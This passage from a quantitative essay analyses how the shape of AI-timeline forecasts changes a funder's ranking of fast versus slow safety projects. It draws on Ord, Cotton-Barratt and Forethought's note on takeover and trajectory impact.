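whatever happens in between. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, or 100 of the units used here. On Ord's forecast, a project with a five-year lag can be worth at most 80 units, one with a thirty-year lag at most 33, and one with a hundred-year lag at most 10. A fast project worth 11 units therefore beats every project that starts to help only after a century, even one that would remove the risk completely.

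Assigning infinite value to human survival would restore the infinity, but the funder would have no way to rank the projects, because the one-year plan also reduces the risk a little and would have infinite value too. If survival has the same finite value in both cases, it multiplies the value of both projects equally and leaves their order unchanged.

A ceiling also weakens the link between the type of tail and the value of the work. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) compared two distributions for global warming this century, an exponential and a power law, both with about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. The power law gives a 1.7% chance of more than 20°C, and the exponential gives 0.0045%. He then assumed that an extra unit of consumption stops becoming more valuable once warming reaches some limit. With η equal to 2, his formulas give these expected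 values for the extra unit, relative to a value of 1 with no warming.

| Worth stops rising at | 5°C | 10°C | 15°C | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10.4 | 12.6 | 13.0 | 13 |
| Power law | 7.9 | 12.8 | 17.0 | infinite |

If the limit is below about 10°C, prevention is more valuable under the thin-tailed distribution. That distribution gives less probability to extreme temperatures but more to moderately high ones, such as 3°C, which matter more when the worth stops rising early. Similarly, thin-tailed AI timelines make slow safety work more valuable if its benefit levels off after a few decades.

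Nordhaus's draft gives a practical test of how much the extremes matter. He imagines an official writing building rules for an earthquake zone. The official first plans only for earthquakes expected once a century, then repeats the exercise with rarer and rarer ones. If the rules stop changing, the calculation has converged. If they change a lot before they settle, he calls this "weak tail dominance". If they never settle, he calls it "strong tail dominance", and there is no best policy. The same test works on the compounding example.

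| Arrivals included | Growth stops in year 30 | Growth never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Up to year 30 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Up to year 100 | 5.3 | 311 |
| All | 6.9 | infinite on a heavy tail |

The version with a ceiling shows weak dominance. Ignoring dates after year 30 would leave out more than three-quarters of the expected value, but a funder could ignore dates after year 100 and still get a reasonable estimate. Weitzman's warning applies in a milder form, because the result is finite but still depends on when growth stops.

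The draft also points out that the theorem does not include policies. If no policy could stop the largest asteroids, they are irrelevant to the choice of policy, however much they add to the expected loss. Likewise, a very late arrival of AI is irrelevant to the choice of slow safety work if other people would have solved the problem anyway.

### Likely tails and tiny probabilities

Some people distrust arguments for slow work because they resemble wagers that offset a tiny chance of winning with a vast reward. The infinite results above are wagers of that kind. On a lognormal curve with a ten-year median, the chance that AI takes more than 1,000 years is 0.0002%, and with uncapped growth, most of the expected value eventually comes from dates even less likely than that. There are also too many such wagers to accept them all. Pindyck gives the example of twelve possible catastrophes, each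 of which would justify spending 10% of national income to avoid if it were the only one, for a total of 120%.

The case for a thirty-year project depends on AI taking more than thirty years, which has a chance of about 30% on Ord's forecast and about 50% on the expert panel's. Even Kokotajlo's forecast, as Ord reads it, leaves a 10% chance that AI takes more than 25 years. *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (Quiggin, 2018) notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls anything with a probability of 0–5% "extremely unlikely", and that most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes, fall in that range. People who buy car insurance therefore act on probabilities much smaller than the chance that AI arrives late.

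The chance that a project makes a difference depends on more than the survival probability. The funder's thirty-year project would cut the risk of a catastrophe by one percentage point if it were ready in time. With S(30) at 33%, it has about a 1 in 300 chance of being what prevents the catastrophe. The one-year plan, which cuts the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, has a chance of only 1 in 1,000, so a funder who avoids long shots would have more reason to reject the plan than the project. If the thirty-year project also had only a one in five chance of working, its chance of preventing the catastrophe would drop to about 1 in 1,500. The plan would then be more likely to prevent the catastrophe and would also have the higher expected value.

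## How the choice of tail changes the ranking of interventions

Two forecasters can agree with Ord that the median wait for transformative AI is 12 years and still disagree about which projects to fund. Half of the probability lies beyond year 12, but the shape of the curve determines how that half is spread over later dates. People often choose the shape by habit. For example, one reply to the forum question *What’s a good probability distribution family to use for AGI timelines?* just pointed out that AI Impacts had used a gamma distribution.

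The four curves below all have a 12-year median.

- Exponential: S(t) = 2^(−t/12)
- Lognormal: S(t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/12) / σ), with σ = 1.08 or σ = 1.65
- Power law: S(t) = 12 / (12 + t)

Here Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, and σ measures the spread of the logarithm of the waiting time. Both values of σ come from Ord's forecast. The narrow lognormal (σ = 1.08) passes through his 10th percentile of 3 years and his median, and the wide one (σ = 1.65) passes through his median and his 90th percentile of 100 years. The power law follows from a constant but very uncertain hazard rate. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) derives a tail that shrinks equally fast from a model in which AI speeds up its own development and the strength of that feedback is uncertain, though it doesn't present its numbers as forecasts.

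| Curve | S(1) | S(10) | S(30) | S(60) | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 94% | 56% | 18% | 3% | 17 years |
| Narrow lognormal | 99% | 57% | 20% | 7% | 22 years |
| Wide lognormal | 93% | 54% | 29% | 16% | 47 years |
| Power law | 92% | 55% | 29% | 17% | infinite |

The curves differ by at most 3 percentage points at ten years, but at sixty years the power law leaves more than five times as much probability as the exponential.

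A curve's width matters more here than its family. Both lognormals have heavy tails, but at thirty years the narrow one is close to the thin-tailed exponential, and the wide one is almost the same as the power law. The wide lognormal and the power law are still almost the same at sixty years, although the lognormal has a mean of 47 years and the power law has an infinite mean. Those means differ because of possible arrival dates centuries away, well beyond the time any project in this comparison needs.

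### The break-even multiplier

Suppose a fast project delivers a benefit B₁ after a lag of L₁ years, and a slow one delivers B₂ after L₂ years. Each keeps its benefit once it has delivered it. The slow project has the higher expected value if

B₂ × S(L₂) > B₁ × S(L₁)

which is the same as

B₂ / B₁ > S(L₁) / S(L₂)

The right-hand side is the break-even multiplier. When the alternative takes effect immediately, S(0) is 1, so the multiplier equals the 1/S(L) used earlier for Ord's book. Its reciprocal is the probability that AI has not arrived by the time the slow project is ready, given that it had not arrived when the fast one was ready. The multiplier therefore does not depend on the curve's shape after the slow project is ready.

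On the exponential curve, the multiplier depends only on the difference between the two lags and doubles with every 12 years of difference. On the power law, it is (12 + L₂) / (12 + L₁), which grows by the same amount with each year added to L₂. The table gives the multipliers relative to a project that takes one year.

| Lag of the slow project | 10 years | 30 years | 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
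| Exponential | 1.7 | 5.3 | 30 |
| Narrow lognormal | 1.7 | 5.0 | 15 |
| Wide lognormal | 1.7 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| Power law | 1.7 | 3.2 | 5.5 |

The funder's original thirty-year project delivered ten times as much as the one-year plan, so it ranks first on all four curves. If it delivered only three times as much, it would rank second on all four. The ranking depends on the choice of tail only if the thirty-year project delivers between about 3.2 and 5.3 times as much as the one-year plan. For a sixty-year project, the range is 5.5 to 30 times.

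These multipliers assume that the one-year plan is as useful in sixty years as it is today. A commenter on Ord's Forethought essay expects most work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well to longer ones, and less well in the other direction. But if the one-year plan became obsolete after twenty years, the thirty-year project would need to deliver only 1.9 to 3.6 times as much, depending on the curve.

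### A ranking that reverses

Suppose the funder has four options: a one-year plan worth 1 unit, a ten-year project worth 2, a thirty-year project worth 4 and a sixty-year project worth 10. The table shows their expected values.

| Curve | One-year plan | Ten-year project | Thirty-year project | Sixty-year project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Narrow lognormal | 0.99 | 1.13 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
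| Wide lognormal | 0.93 | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.65 |
| Power law | 0.92 | 1.09 | 1.14 | 1.67 |

The sixty-year project ranks last under the first two curves and first under the other two. The one-year plan drops from second place to last, although its value hardly changes. A funder could reach either ranking from the same median, and lognormal curves alone can produce both.

### Fitting a curve to a few points

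Forecasters usually state two or three points, and an analyst or program fits one of these curves through them. The choice of points can change the tail as much as the choice of curve family.

Cook and Corlouer ask users of their spending model for two dates and the probability of AGI by each, then fit a lognormal to them. As a guide, they cite Metaculus's forecast from October 6, 2022, which gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving before 2030, 50% before 2040 and 75% before 2072. They warn that different pairs of these quartiles give different distributions. Counting from 2022, the pairs imply the following:

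| Quartiles used | What the curve implies for the third | Probability after 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 and 2040 | about 2062 instead of 2072 | 11% |
| 2030 and 2072 | 2042 instead of 2040 | 16% |
| 2040 and 2072 | about 2028 instead of 2030 | 17% |

A project that would produce results in 2100 would need to deliver about nine times as much as a one-year project on the first curve and about six times as much on the last. For a thirty-year project, all three curves give multipliers between 2.6 and 3.0, because year 30 falls between the stated quartiles.

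A lognormal can also put too little probability on the next few years, because its density starts at zero. Cook and Corlouer note that a curve with more probability in those years would have raised their model's recommended initial spending.

Ord's forecast raises the same difficulty, because no lognormal can match all three of its points. The narrow lognormal reaches 90% after 48 years, as calculated earlier, instead of his stated 100. The wide one reaches 10% after 1.4 years instead of 3, and gives a 20% chance of transformative AI within three years, double his figure. One solution is to use the narrow curve before the median and the wide curve after it. This gives multipliers of 3.4 for a thirty-year project and 6.0 for a sixty-year one, close to those of the wide curve.

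Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found cases where the fitted curves differed greatly from respondents' stated forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the main paper on AI Impacts' 2023 survey, fitted a gamma curve to three points stated by each researcher. A gamma curve has two parameters, so it generally can't pass through all three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to about one in 5,000.

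The fitting method caused much of this error. It minimised the squared differences between stated and fitted probabilities, so it gave a gap of 5 percentage points the same weight at 50% as at 99%. But moving from 99% to 94% makes a late arrival six times as likely. Adamczewski recommends a measure that penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, or curves flexible enough to pass through all three points. He knows of no strong argument for any particular family of curves.

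When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones, the combined forecast of all respondents barely moved, because most of the original fits were acceptable. The method of combining individual forecasts mattered far more. The survey's published forecast for the automation of all occupations averages everyone's probabilities and doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski's preferred forecast, which uses the median probability for each year and combines the questions about tasks and occupations, reaches 80% in 2103, though he has very low confidence that the median is the better choice. So a funder relying on one person's forecast should check the fitted curve against that person's answers, while a funder relying on a survey should first find out how the analysts combined the responses.

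The wording of the question can matter even more. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports on a newer AI Impacts survey, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026. The 50% date was 2042 for machines that can do every task and 2098 for the automation of every occupation. On exponential curves with those medians, the chance of waiting more than thirty years from the survey date is 31% for tasks and 75% for occupations. That gap of 44 percentage points is four times the gap between the highest and lowest S(30) on the four curves with a 12-year median.

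### Cut-offs, "never" and ceilings

Some calculations stop at a fixed date, often 2100. A funder might do this because forecasts beyond that date seem too speculative to use. This counts safety work as useless if AI arrives after the cutoff.

For a thirty-year project started in 2026, this removes most of the difference between the four tails.

| Curve | S(30) | Chance of arrival between year 30 and 2100 | Multiplier with no cut-off | Multiplier with the cut-off |
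|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 18% | 16% | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Narrow lognormal | 20% | 15% | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Wide lognormal | 29% | 15% | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Power law | 29% | 15% | 3.2 | 5.4 |

With the cut-off, the 4-unit project is worth less than the one-year plan on every curve. A sixty-year project would have to deliver between 27 and 54 times as much as the plan, because it would help only if AI arrived in the 14 years between its completion and 2100. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to total 100% doesn't change the ranking, since it multiplies the value of both projects by the same factor. A funder who wants to stop at 2100 can instead count all later arrivals as happening that year. This gives the correct value for any project that is ready by then and whose benefit doesn't change afterwards.

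Cook and Corlouer's results contain a cut-off of this kind. They computed their best spending schedules only up to 2100 but valued the baseline, a constant schedule, over an unlimited period, so they describe the reported gains as lower bounds. The smallest gain among their scenarios with a median of 2050 is 1.55%. The lognormal distribution for those scenarios puts about 14% of its probability after 2100, compared with less than 0.1% for their 2030 scenarios. The cut-off therefore probably understates the gain most for people with long timelines.

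Subtracting the probability that AI never arrives, as the funder should, has the same mathematical effect as a cut-off. If n is that probability, the multiplier becomes

(S(L₁) − n) / (S(L₂) − n)

Subtracting n lowers both numbers but reduces the smaller one by a larger proportion, so the slow project loses more. On the wide lognormal, if 5 of the 16 percentage points beyond year 60 represent "never", the multiplier for a sixty-year project rises from 5.7 to 7.7.

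Surveys don't always separate late arrival from no arrival. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel left a 20% probability after 2100, which could mean the next century or never. Interpolating between the panel's dates gives an S(30), the probability of no arrival within thirty years, of about 52%. If the whole 20% means a later arrival, a thirty-year project needs to deliver about 1.9 times as much as an immediate one to match its expected value. If it all means "never", the multiple is 0.8/0.32, or 2.5.

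The tail also matters less when the benefit has a ceiling. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the probability of a good outcome follows an S-shaped curve as preparation improves, so work done after the curve levels off adds little. The next table uses a simpler profile, in which a project's benefit grows by one unit a year and then stops growing.

| Growth stops after | 30 years | 60 years | 100 years | Never |
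|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 14.3 | 16.8 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Narrow lognormal | 14.7 | 18.3 | 19.9 | 21.5 |
| Wide lognormal | 15.1 | 21.6 | 26.7 | 46.8 |
| Power law | 15.0 | 21.5 | 26.8 | infinite |

If growth stops after thirty years, the choice of curve changes the expected value by about 6%. If growth lasts a century, the highest expected value among the curves is 55% above the lowest. For a project like this, the funder may learn more by working out when growth will stop than by studying the tail.

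### Choices that don't depend on the tail

Many of the projects Ord lists, such as books and doctorates, take about five years. On all four curves, a five-year project has a break-even multiplier between 1.25 and 1.33 relative to a one-year project, so anyone who accepts the 12-year median can decide about such work without considering the tail. The median and the probability of a very early arrival still matter.

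The tail also has little effect on the choice between two slow projects with similar lags. To be worth as much as a 30-year project, a 35-year project needs to do 12% more good under the wide lognormal and 33% more under the exponential. Estimates of how much good such projects would do are rarely accurate enough for that difference to matter.

Some policies make sense whatever the forecast, so they don't require an estimate of S(60). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends continuing to invest in innovation regardless of beliefs about timelines, and basing safety and security measures on what AI systems can actually do.

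### Finding the probability that decides

When the tail might matter, a funder can find out with a short calculation:

1. Estimate both lags and the ratio of the two benefits, B₂/B₁.
2. Calculate S(L₂) on several curves that fit the forecast's stated points equally well, and subtract any probability of "never".
3. Divide S(L₁) by the benefit ratio. The result is the survival probability at which the ranking flips.
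4. If all the curves fall on the same side of that threshold, the choice of tail doesn't matter. If they don't, set the curves aside and judge the probability directly.

For the 4-unit thirty-year project and the one-year plan, the threshold is about 0.95/4, or 24%. Two of the four curves favour the plan, at 18% and 20%, and two favour the project, both at 29%. The funder therefore has to judge whether the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by 2056 is more or less than 24%. That chance depends on treaties, missing ideas and the growth of computing power, and the funder can look for evidence on each. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's forecast of less than 10% should choose the plan, someone who shares the expert panel's forecast of about 50% should choose the project, and neither needs to debate heavy tails to decide.

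A direct judgement depends on how the question is asked. Adamczewski reports the median answers to two versions of the 2023 survey's question about machines that can do every task. Researchers asked for dates put a 50% chance at 20 years and a 90% chance at 50 years. Those asked for probabilities gave 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. On a lognormal curve through the first pair of answers, the chance of waiting more than 40 years is about 17%, compared with 50% for the second group. The funder should therefore estimate the probability for 2056 and also name the year by which AI has a 76% chance of arriving. If the answers conflict, the funder should work out why before relying on either.

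The benefit ratio may be even less certain than the tail. If the thirty-year project could deliver anywhere from 2 to 8 units, the threshold could be anywhere from 12% to 47%, and all four curves give tail probabilities inside that range. Studying the project further would then help more than refining the forecast.

A benefit that builds up gradually has no single lag to use in the second step. The funder can instead calculate the full expected value on each curve, find the years that account for most of the gain, and judge the survival probability there. In the compounding example, years 20 to 30 supplied 55% of the expected value, so S(25) would be a sensible probability to examine.

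### Averaging the curves or minimising regret

A funder who can't choose between the curves can assign a probability to each and average the results. With equal weights on all four, the expected values are 0.95 for the one-year plan, 1.11 for the ten-year project, 0.95 for the thirty-year project and 1.08 for the sixty-year project. The ten-year project narrowly comes first, but the sixty-year project would overtake it if the funder gave the wide lognormal and the power law together more than about 53% of the weight.

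Another approach uses no weights. An option's regret on a curve is how much less value it has than the best option on that curve. The funder finds each option's largest regret across the curves and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| | Average value | Largest regret | Curve with the largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year plan | 0.95 | 0.74 | Power law |
| Ten-year project | 1.11 | 0.58 | Power law |
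| Thirty-year project | 0.95 | 0.52 | Power law |
| Sixty-year project | 1.08 | 0.81 | Exponential |

This rule selects the thirty-year project, which isn't the best option on any of the four curves but never does extremely badly compared with the alternatives. That may appeal to a funder who has to defend the decision afterwards, though choosing it gives up expected value.

The rule also has a defect that averaging avoids. Losing the sixty-year project shouldn't affect the funder's decision, since the funder wasn't going to choose it. But without it, the ten-year project's largest regret falls from 0.58 to 0.07, below the thirty-year project's 0.42, and the rule switches to the ten-year project. The result depends just as heavily on which curves the funder includes, because a curve that almost nobody believes counts as much as any other.

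People who recommend "robust" strategies may mean either approach. Cook and Corlouer take the averaging approach. Cook assigned a range of values to nearly every input of the model, drew many random combinations and looked for the spending rate that did best on average. The best fixed rate was 4–6% of capital a year, though he cautioned that he had used few samples. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* is closer to the other approach. It advises planners to prepare for plausible, consequential scenarios without first agreeing on their probabilities, as defence planners do for a crisis over Taiwan. This works well for contingency plans, which are cheap enough to make for several scenarios at once. It is less helpful to a funder who can afford only one project, because every project on the list suits some plausible scenario.

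Averaging helps that funder because it reduces the choice to one probability they can judge directly. The sixty-year project beats the ten-year one if 10 × S(60) is greater than 2 × S(10). Since S(10) is about 55% on all four curves, the funder only has to decide whether the chance of waiting more than sixty years exceeds about 11%.

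## Whether work counts for more if AI comes early or late

The calculations so far have counted a unit of work the same whenever AI arrives. But one more researcher could matter a great deal if AI arrives while only a few hundred people work on safety, and much less if it arrives after tens of thousands have joined them. Leverage is how much good a unit of work does, given a particular arrival date. To include it, a funder can let b(t) measure the amount of work a project has completed, rather than the good that work does, and multiply it by a leverage weight, w(t):

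expected value = ∫ f(t) w(t) b(t) dt

On the invented forecast from the first section, the thirty-year project completes 10 units of work and has a 25% chance of being ready in time, while the one-year plan completes 1 unit. If work counts in full when AI arrives before year 30, but only a fraction w as much when it arrives later, the project has an expected value of 2.5w and the plan 0.75 + 0.25w. The project is then better only if w is more than a third, so two funders who agree on every probability can still disagree about which one to fund because they use different values of w.

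### Two models from 2015

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a 2015 technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt compared safety work for two scenarios. In scenario S (soon), roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years. In scenario L (later), it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. He left out later dates because he thought current work would probably matter less in those cases.

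One model covers direct work, meaning work on the safety problem itself. For either scenario, X, it uses these quantities:

- p(X) is the probability of the scenario.
- r(X) is the total amount of relevant work that people will do on the problem before they need a solution.
- n(X) is the relevance of a unit of work done today, which is lower if today's researchers can't foresee what kind of AI they are preparing for.
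- m(X) is the chance that one more unit of work solves the problem.
- v(X) is the expected value of that unit, p(X) × m(X).

Nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, and the possible answers span several orders of magnitude. If the difficulty is equally likely to fall within each doubling, going from 10 to 20 researcher-years raises the chance of success as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, which costs a hundred times more. The chance of success then rises with the logarithm of the total, and one more unit adds an amount proportional to n(X)/r(X). Dividing the value of work for S by the value of work for L gives

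v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

The other model covers growth work, which increases the people, money, knowledge or influence available later. It assumes that work attracts more work, so the total grows exponentially and a 1% boost today is still a 1% boost when AI arrives. With logarithmic returns, that boost is worth the same at any date, because ln(1.01r) − ln(r) is always ln(1.01). If h(X) is all the work that people have done on the problem so far, one more unit is a boost of 1/h(X), and the ratio becomes

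v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)]

For the numbers, Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at his institute to guess.

| Ratio | Guesses | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, p(S)/p(L) | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, n(S)/n(L) | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, r(L)/r(S) | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work so far, h(L)/h(S) | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

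For direct work, multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so a unit of work aimed at early AI is worth about three times as much as one aimed at late AI, even though late AI is more than four times as likely. For growth work, multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so a unit aimed at late AI is worth about 1.5 times as much as one aimed at early AI.

These are informal guesses from a handful of colleagues. The eight guesses about probability aren't independent, because they followed a group discussion. Combining the lowest guess for each ratio gives 0.12 for direct work, and combining the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. He designed the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them. He concluded only that neither scenario is several orders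 of magnitude more important than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one often beats a typical opportunity in the other.

The fuller versions in his appendix include two more ratios. One compares how many orders of magnitude the difficulty of each problem might span. The other compares how fast the two fields grow and is used only for growth work. He expected both to be close to 1 and left them out of the simple versions.

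The assumption of logarithmic returns matters more. If the chance of success rose with the square root of total work instead, the tenfold difference in r would count for a factor of only 3.2, and the ratio for direct work would fall from 3.3 to about 1. The ratio for growth work would fall from 0.66 to 0.21, because a lasting 1% boost would then be worth more in a larger field.

The 2015 probabilities are out of date. Ord's forecast, though for a somewhat different event, gives about a 60% chance of arrival within 20 years and a 24% chance in the following 50, a ratio of 2.5 instead of 0.22. With the other medians unchanged, direct work for early AI would be worth 38 times as much as direct work for late AI, and growth work 7.6 times as much. But the other medians have probably changed too. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt suspected that people avoided preparing for early AI because they didn't want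 to spend twenty years on work that would probably look wasted afterwards. By 2026 Ord was seeing many more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones. If most past work has aimed at early AI, h(L)/h(S) may now be below 1. On Ord's probabilities, growth work is worth more for late AI than for early AI if that ratio is below 0.4.

### When other people's work grows

The same reasoning gives a leverage weight for any arrival date. If r(t) is the total work people will have done by year t, the weight for direct work is r(0)/r(t). If that total grows by 20% a year, it will be about 240 times as large after thirty years (1.2^30), so a unit of direct work does about 1/240 as much good if AI arrives then as it would if AI arrived today. Technical AI safety organisations have grown at a similar rate, 21% a year.

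The table applies this weight to Ord's forecast, interpolated as before and spread evenly over the first three years. The break-even multiplier compares a thirty-year project of direct work with one that takes effect immediately. The last column uses the earlier compounding example, in which a research community grows by 10% a year until year 30.

| Growth in everyone's total work | Leverage weight at year 30 | Break-even multiplier | Share of the community's value from arrivals after year 30 |
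|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 78% |
| 20% a year for 15 years | 1/15 | 11 | 65% |
| 10% a year for 30 years | 1/17 | 19 | 47% |
| 20% a year for 30 years | 1/240 | 150 | 14% |

Leverage can therefore cancel the dominance of late dates. Without leverage, the thirty-year project needed to complete 3 times as much work as the immediate one, and in the funder's example it completed 10 times as much. With leverage, 10 times as much isn't enough in any row where the total grows. If the total kept growing by 20% a year after year 30, late AI arrival dates would account for only 1.5% of the community's value.

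Work that compounds can offset the falling weight only if it grows about as fast as everyone else's. In the third row, the community and the total both grow by 10% a year, so the community keeps its share, and scenarios where AI arrives late still account for nearly half the value of its work. In the last row, its share shrinks every year. A movement that doubles in size while the field grows tenfold loses influence over the outcome, at least if its members do the same kind of work as everyone else.

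A falling weight also removes the infinite expected values that appeared earlier. If total work forever grows faster than the project, w(t)b(t) eventually shrinks exponentially, so the expected value is finite even if the distribution of AI timelines has a fat tail.

The second and last rows differ in how long the field keeps growing, which nobody knows. Thirty more years of growth at 21% a year would take technical AI safety organisations from about 600 people to more than 180,000. That could happen if governments start to treat AI as they treat defence, but growth could also stop much sooner. Uncertainty about ceilings made slow work hard to value, and it also applies to the field that slow work competes with. There, a lower ceiling has the opposite effect, because it makes each late unit of work more valuable.

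Uncertainty about the field's size also raises the expected value of late work. If the total in thirty years is equally likely to be 2 or 50 times today's, late work should get the average of the weights 1/2 and 1/50, which is 26%. Averaging the totals first gives 26 times today's, and a weight of only 1/26, or 4%. Cotton-Barratt makes this point about his own ratio, which should compare the expected values of 1/r rather than of r. Most of the value of preparing for late AI may therefore lie in futures where the field has shrunk or stagnated.

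AI itself could increase the total amount of safety work. Forethought expects that longer timelines make an extended period of safely using human-level AI workers more likely. Anyone with money could then hire as many equally skilled AI workers as they could afford, without searching for and training each one. That would reduce the value of a safety researcher's work today if AI comes late, but increase the value of money saved until then.

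*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) guesses that superintelligence created immediately would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point, though it calls both figures very uncertain. A constant yearly reduction is compatible with diminishing returns to research. If returns are logarithmic and total work grows exponentially, the risk falls by the same amount every year because the logarithm of total work rises by the same amount. The field then does more work each year to make the same progress, so each unit of work contributes less.

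The relevance term, n(X), partly overlaps with the depreciation of research described earlier. If a funder has already reduced b(t) because research on today's AI will go out of date, they shouldn't reduce w(t) for the same reason.

### What the future is worth without a takeover

Cotton-Barratt's models measure success as solving the safety problem. Forethought's January 2026 note, by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, points out that the value of solving it also depends on what happens afterwards. Preventing AI from taking control achieves less if a dictator then does so. The note separates two kinds of impact:

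takeover impact = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future without one

trajectory impact = improvement in the future without takeover × chance of avoiding takeover

The note compares three dates for the full automation of AI research, which would probably come before transformative AI in the sense used elsewhere.

If transformative AI arrives by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely have developed it, in a world much like the present one. Improvements in software could then make AI far more capable very quickly, before governments have agreed on any binding treaties. People in AI safety would have a lot of money from investments in AI companies, but not enough time to spend most of it well.

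By 2035, AI at today's level or above would have been spreading through the economy for a decade, and institutions would have had time to get used to it. The United States would probably still lead, though China might have overtaken it. By 2045 the two countries would be about equally likely to lead. AI would probably improve more slowly after research was automated, giving people longer to react. But the safety community might have money and few good ways to spend it if the field were crowded or the leading projects were in China.

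MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the value of the future in these scenarios, assuming that AI doesn't take over. They treated a future as valuable only if it comes close to the best achievable. They estimated the chance of avoiding each of four dangers that would prevent such a future, then multiplied these probabilities together. Each probability is conditional on avoiding the dangers in the rows above it.

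| Danger avoided (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people control almost everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Another global catastrophe, such as a war or pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Too few people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People lock in bad ideas or fail to strike good bargains | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
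| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill both rate the 2035 future highest. On Taylor's estimates, it is worth 1.29 times as much as the 2027 future and 1.93 times as much as the 2045 future. On MacAskill's, the ratios are 1.54 and 1.58. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.157 rather than the published 0.14, which would lower her 2045 ratio to about 1.75.

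The middle date comes out best because the risk of a coup falls as AI arrives later, while the risk of Chinese dominance rises. Taylor puts the chance of a coup, if the United States dominates, at 22% in the 2027 scenario, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045, since a slower and better-prepared transition makes coups harder. But she thinks the chance that China gains a decisive advantage rises from 10% to 30% and then 50%, and that about half of such cases would lead to extreme concentration of power. MacAskill also expects the American lead to shrink and gives similar odds of extreme concentration under China. If either trend were much weaker, the best date could change.

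Taylor and MacAskill agree for mostly different reasons, which makes their agreement less reassuring than it looks. Most of Taylor's drop between 2035 and 2045 comes from the last danger, where she fears that AI-generated ideas could change people's values in ways they wouldn't endorse. Most of MacAskill's drop comes from the danger above it, because he thinks fewer people with good values would hold power. He barely changes his estimate for the last danger and says he is particularly unsure of it.

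The authors put little weight on the numbers. They had expected the future to be most valuable on long timelines, but changed their minds while doing the exercise. They could easily have rated the 2027 future highest with a slightly different model or on another day. They attach more importance to the conceptual point that anyone trying to reduce takeover risk has to ask what the future would be worth if they succeeded.

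The ratios are also small compared with the other factors. If total safety work grew by 20% a year, it would be 4.3 times as large in 2035 as in 2027. With logarithmic returns, a unit of direct work would then reduce takeover risk 4.3 times as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one. After dividing by either ratio (1.29 or 1.54), work would still count about three times as much in the early scenario.

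Forethought thinks it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start immediately should focus on shorter timelines, where skilled people would be scarcer than money. Funders have less reason to do so, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well within a year or two. More time would let them build organisations and possibly pay for AI researchers. Forethought therefore suggests that funders who want to prevent takeover focus on scenarios closer to 2035.

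Forethought gives different advice for trajectory impact. Work to improve a future without AI takeover is useless if AI takes over, so it counts for more in safer scenarios. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% on an early date and 80% on a late one, the same improvement would be worth a third more on the late date. Forethought expects takeover to be less likely on longer timelines, partly because people plan to use weaker, trusted AI to watch over stronger systems, which works better when capabilities rise slowly. Its main doubt is that current AI may be unusually safe because it learned about human values from human writing, and a later kind of AI might not be. It still tentatively recommends that people doing trajectory work focus on dates such as 2045.

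All of this concerns leverage, which a person choosing a scenario to prepare for must still multiply by that scenario's probability. Take a researcher who could cut takeover risk by 2 percentage points if research is automated in 2027, or by 1 point if it is automated in 2035. By the note's ratios, the researcher's leverage is 1.3 to 1.6 times as high in the early scenario. If 2035 is more than 1.6 times as probable as 2027, the researcher should prepare for 2035.

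### Which kind of work transfers

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that most people should focus on short timelines even if they accept that forecasts should be broad. Greenblatt, the commenter mentioned earlier, gives even odds of fully automated AI research within five years and about 25% within two and a half. Those probabilities support his advice, but he argues mainly that work on short timelines has more leverage. He thinks short timelines are more neglected and carry more risk, and that people can target their work better because less of the world will have changed by then. He also expects people to think more clearly about concrete, nearby events than about distant ones.

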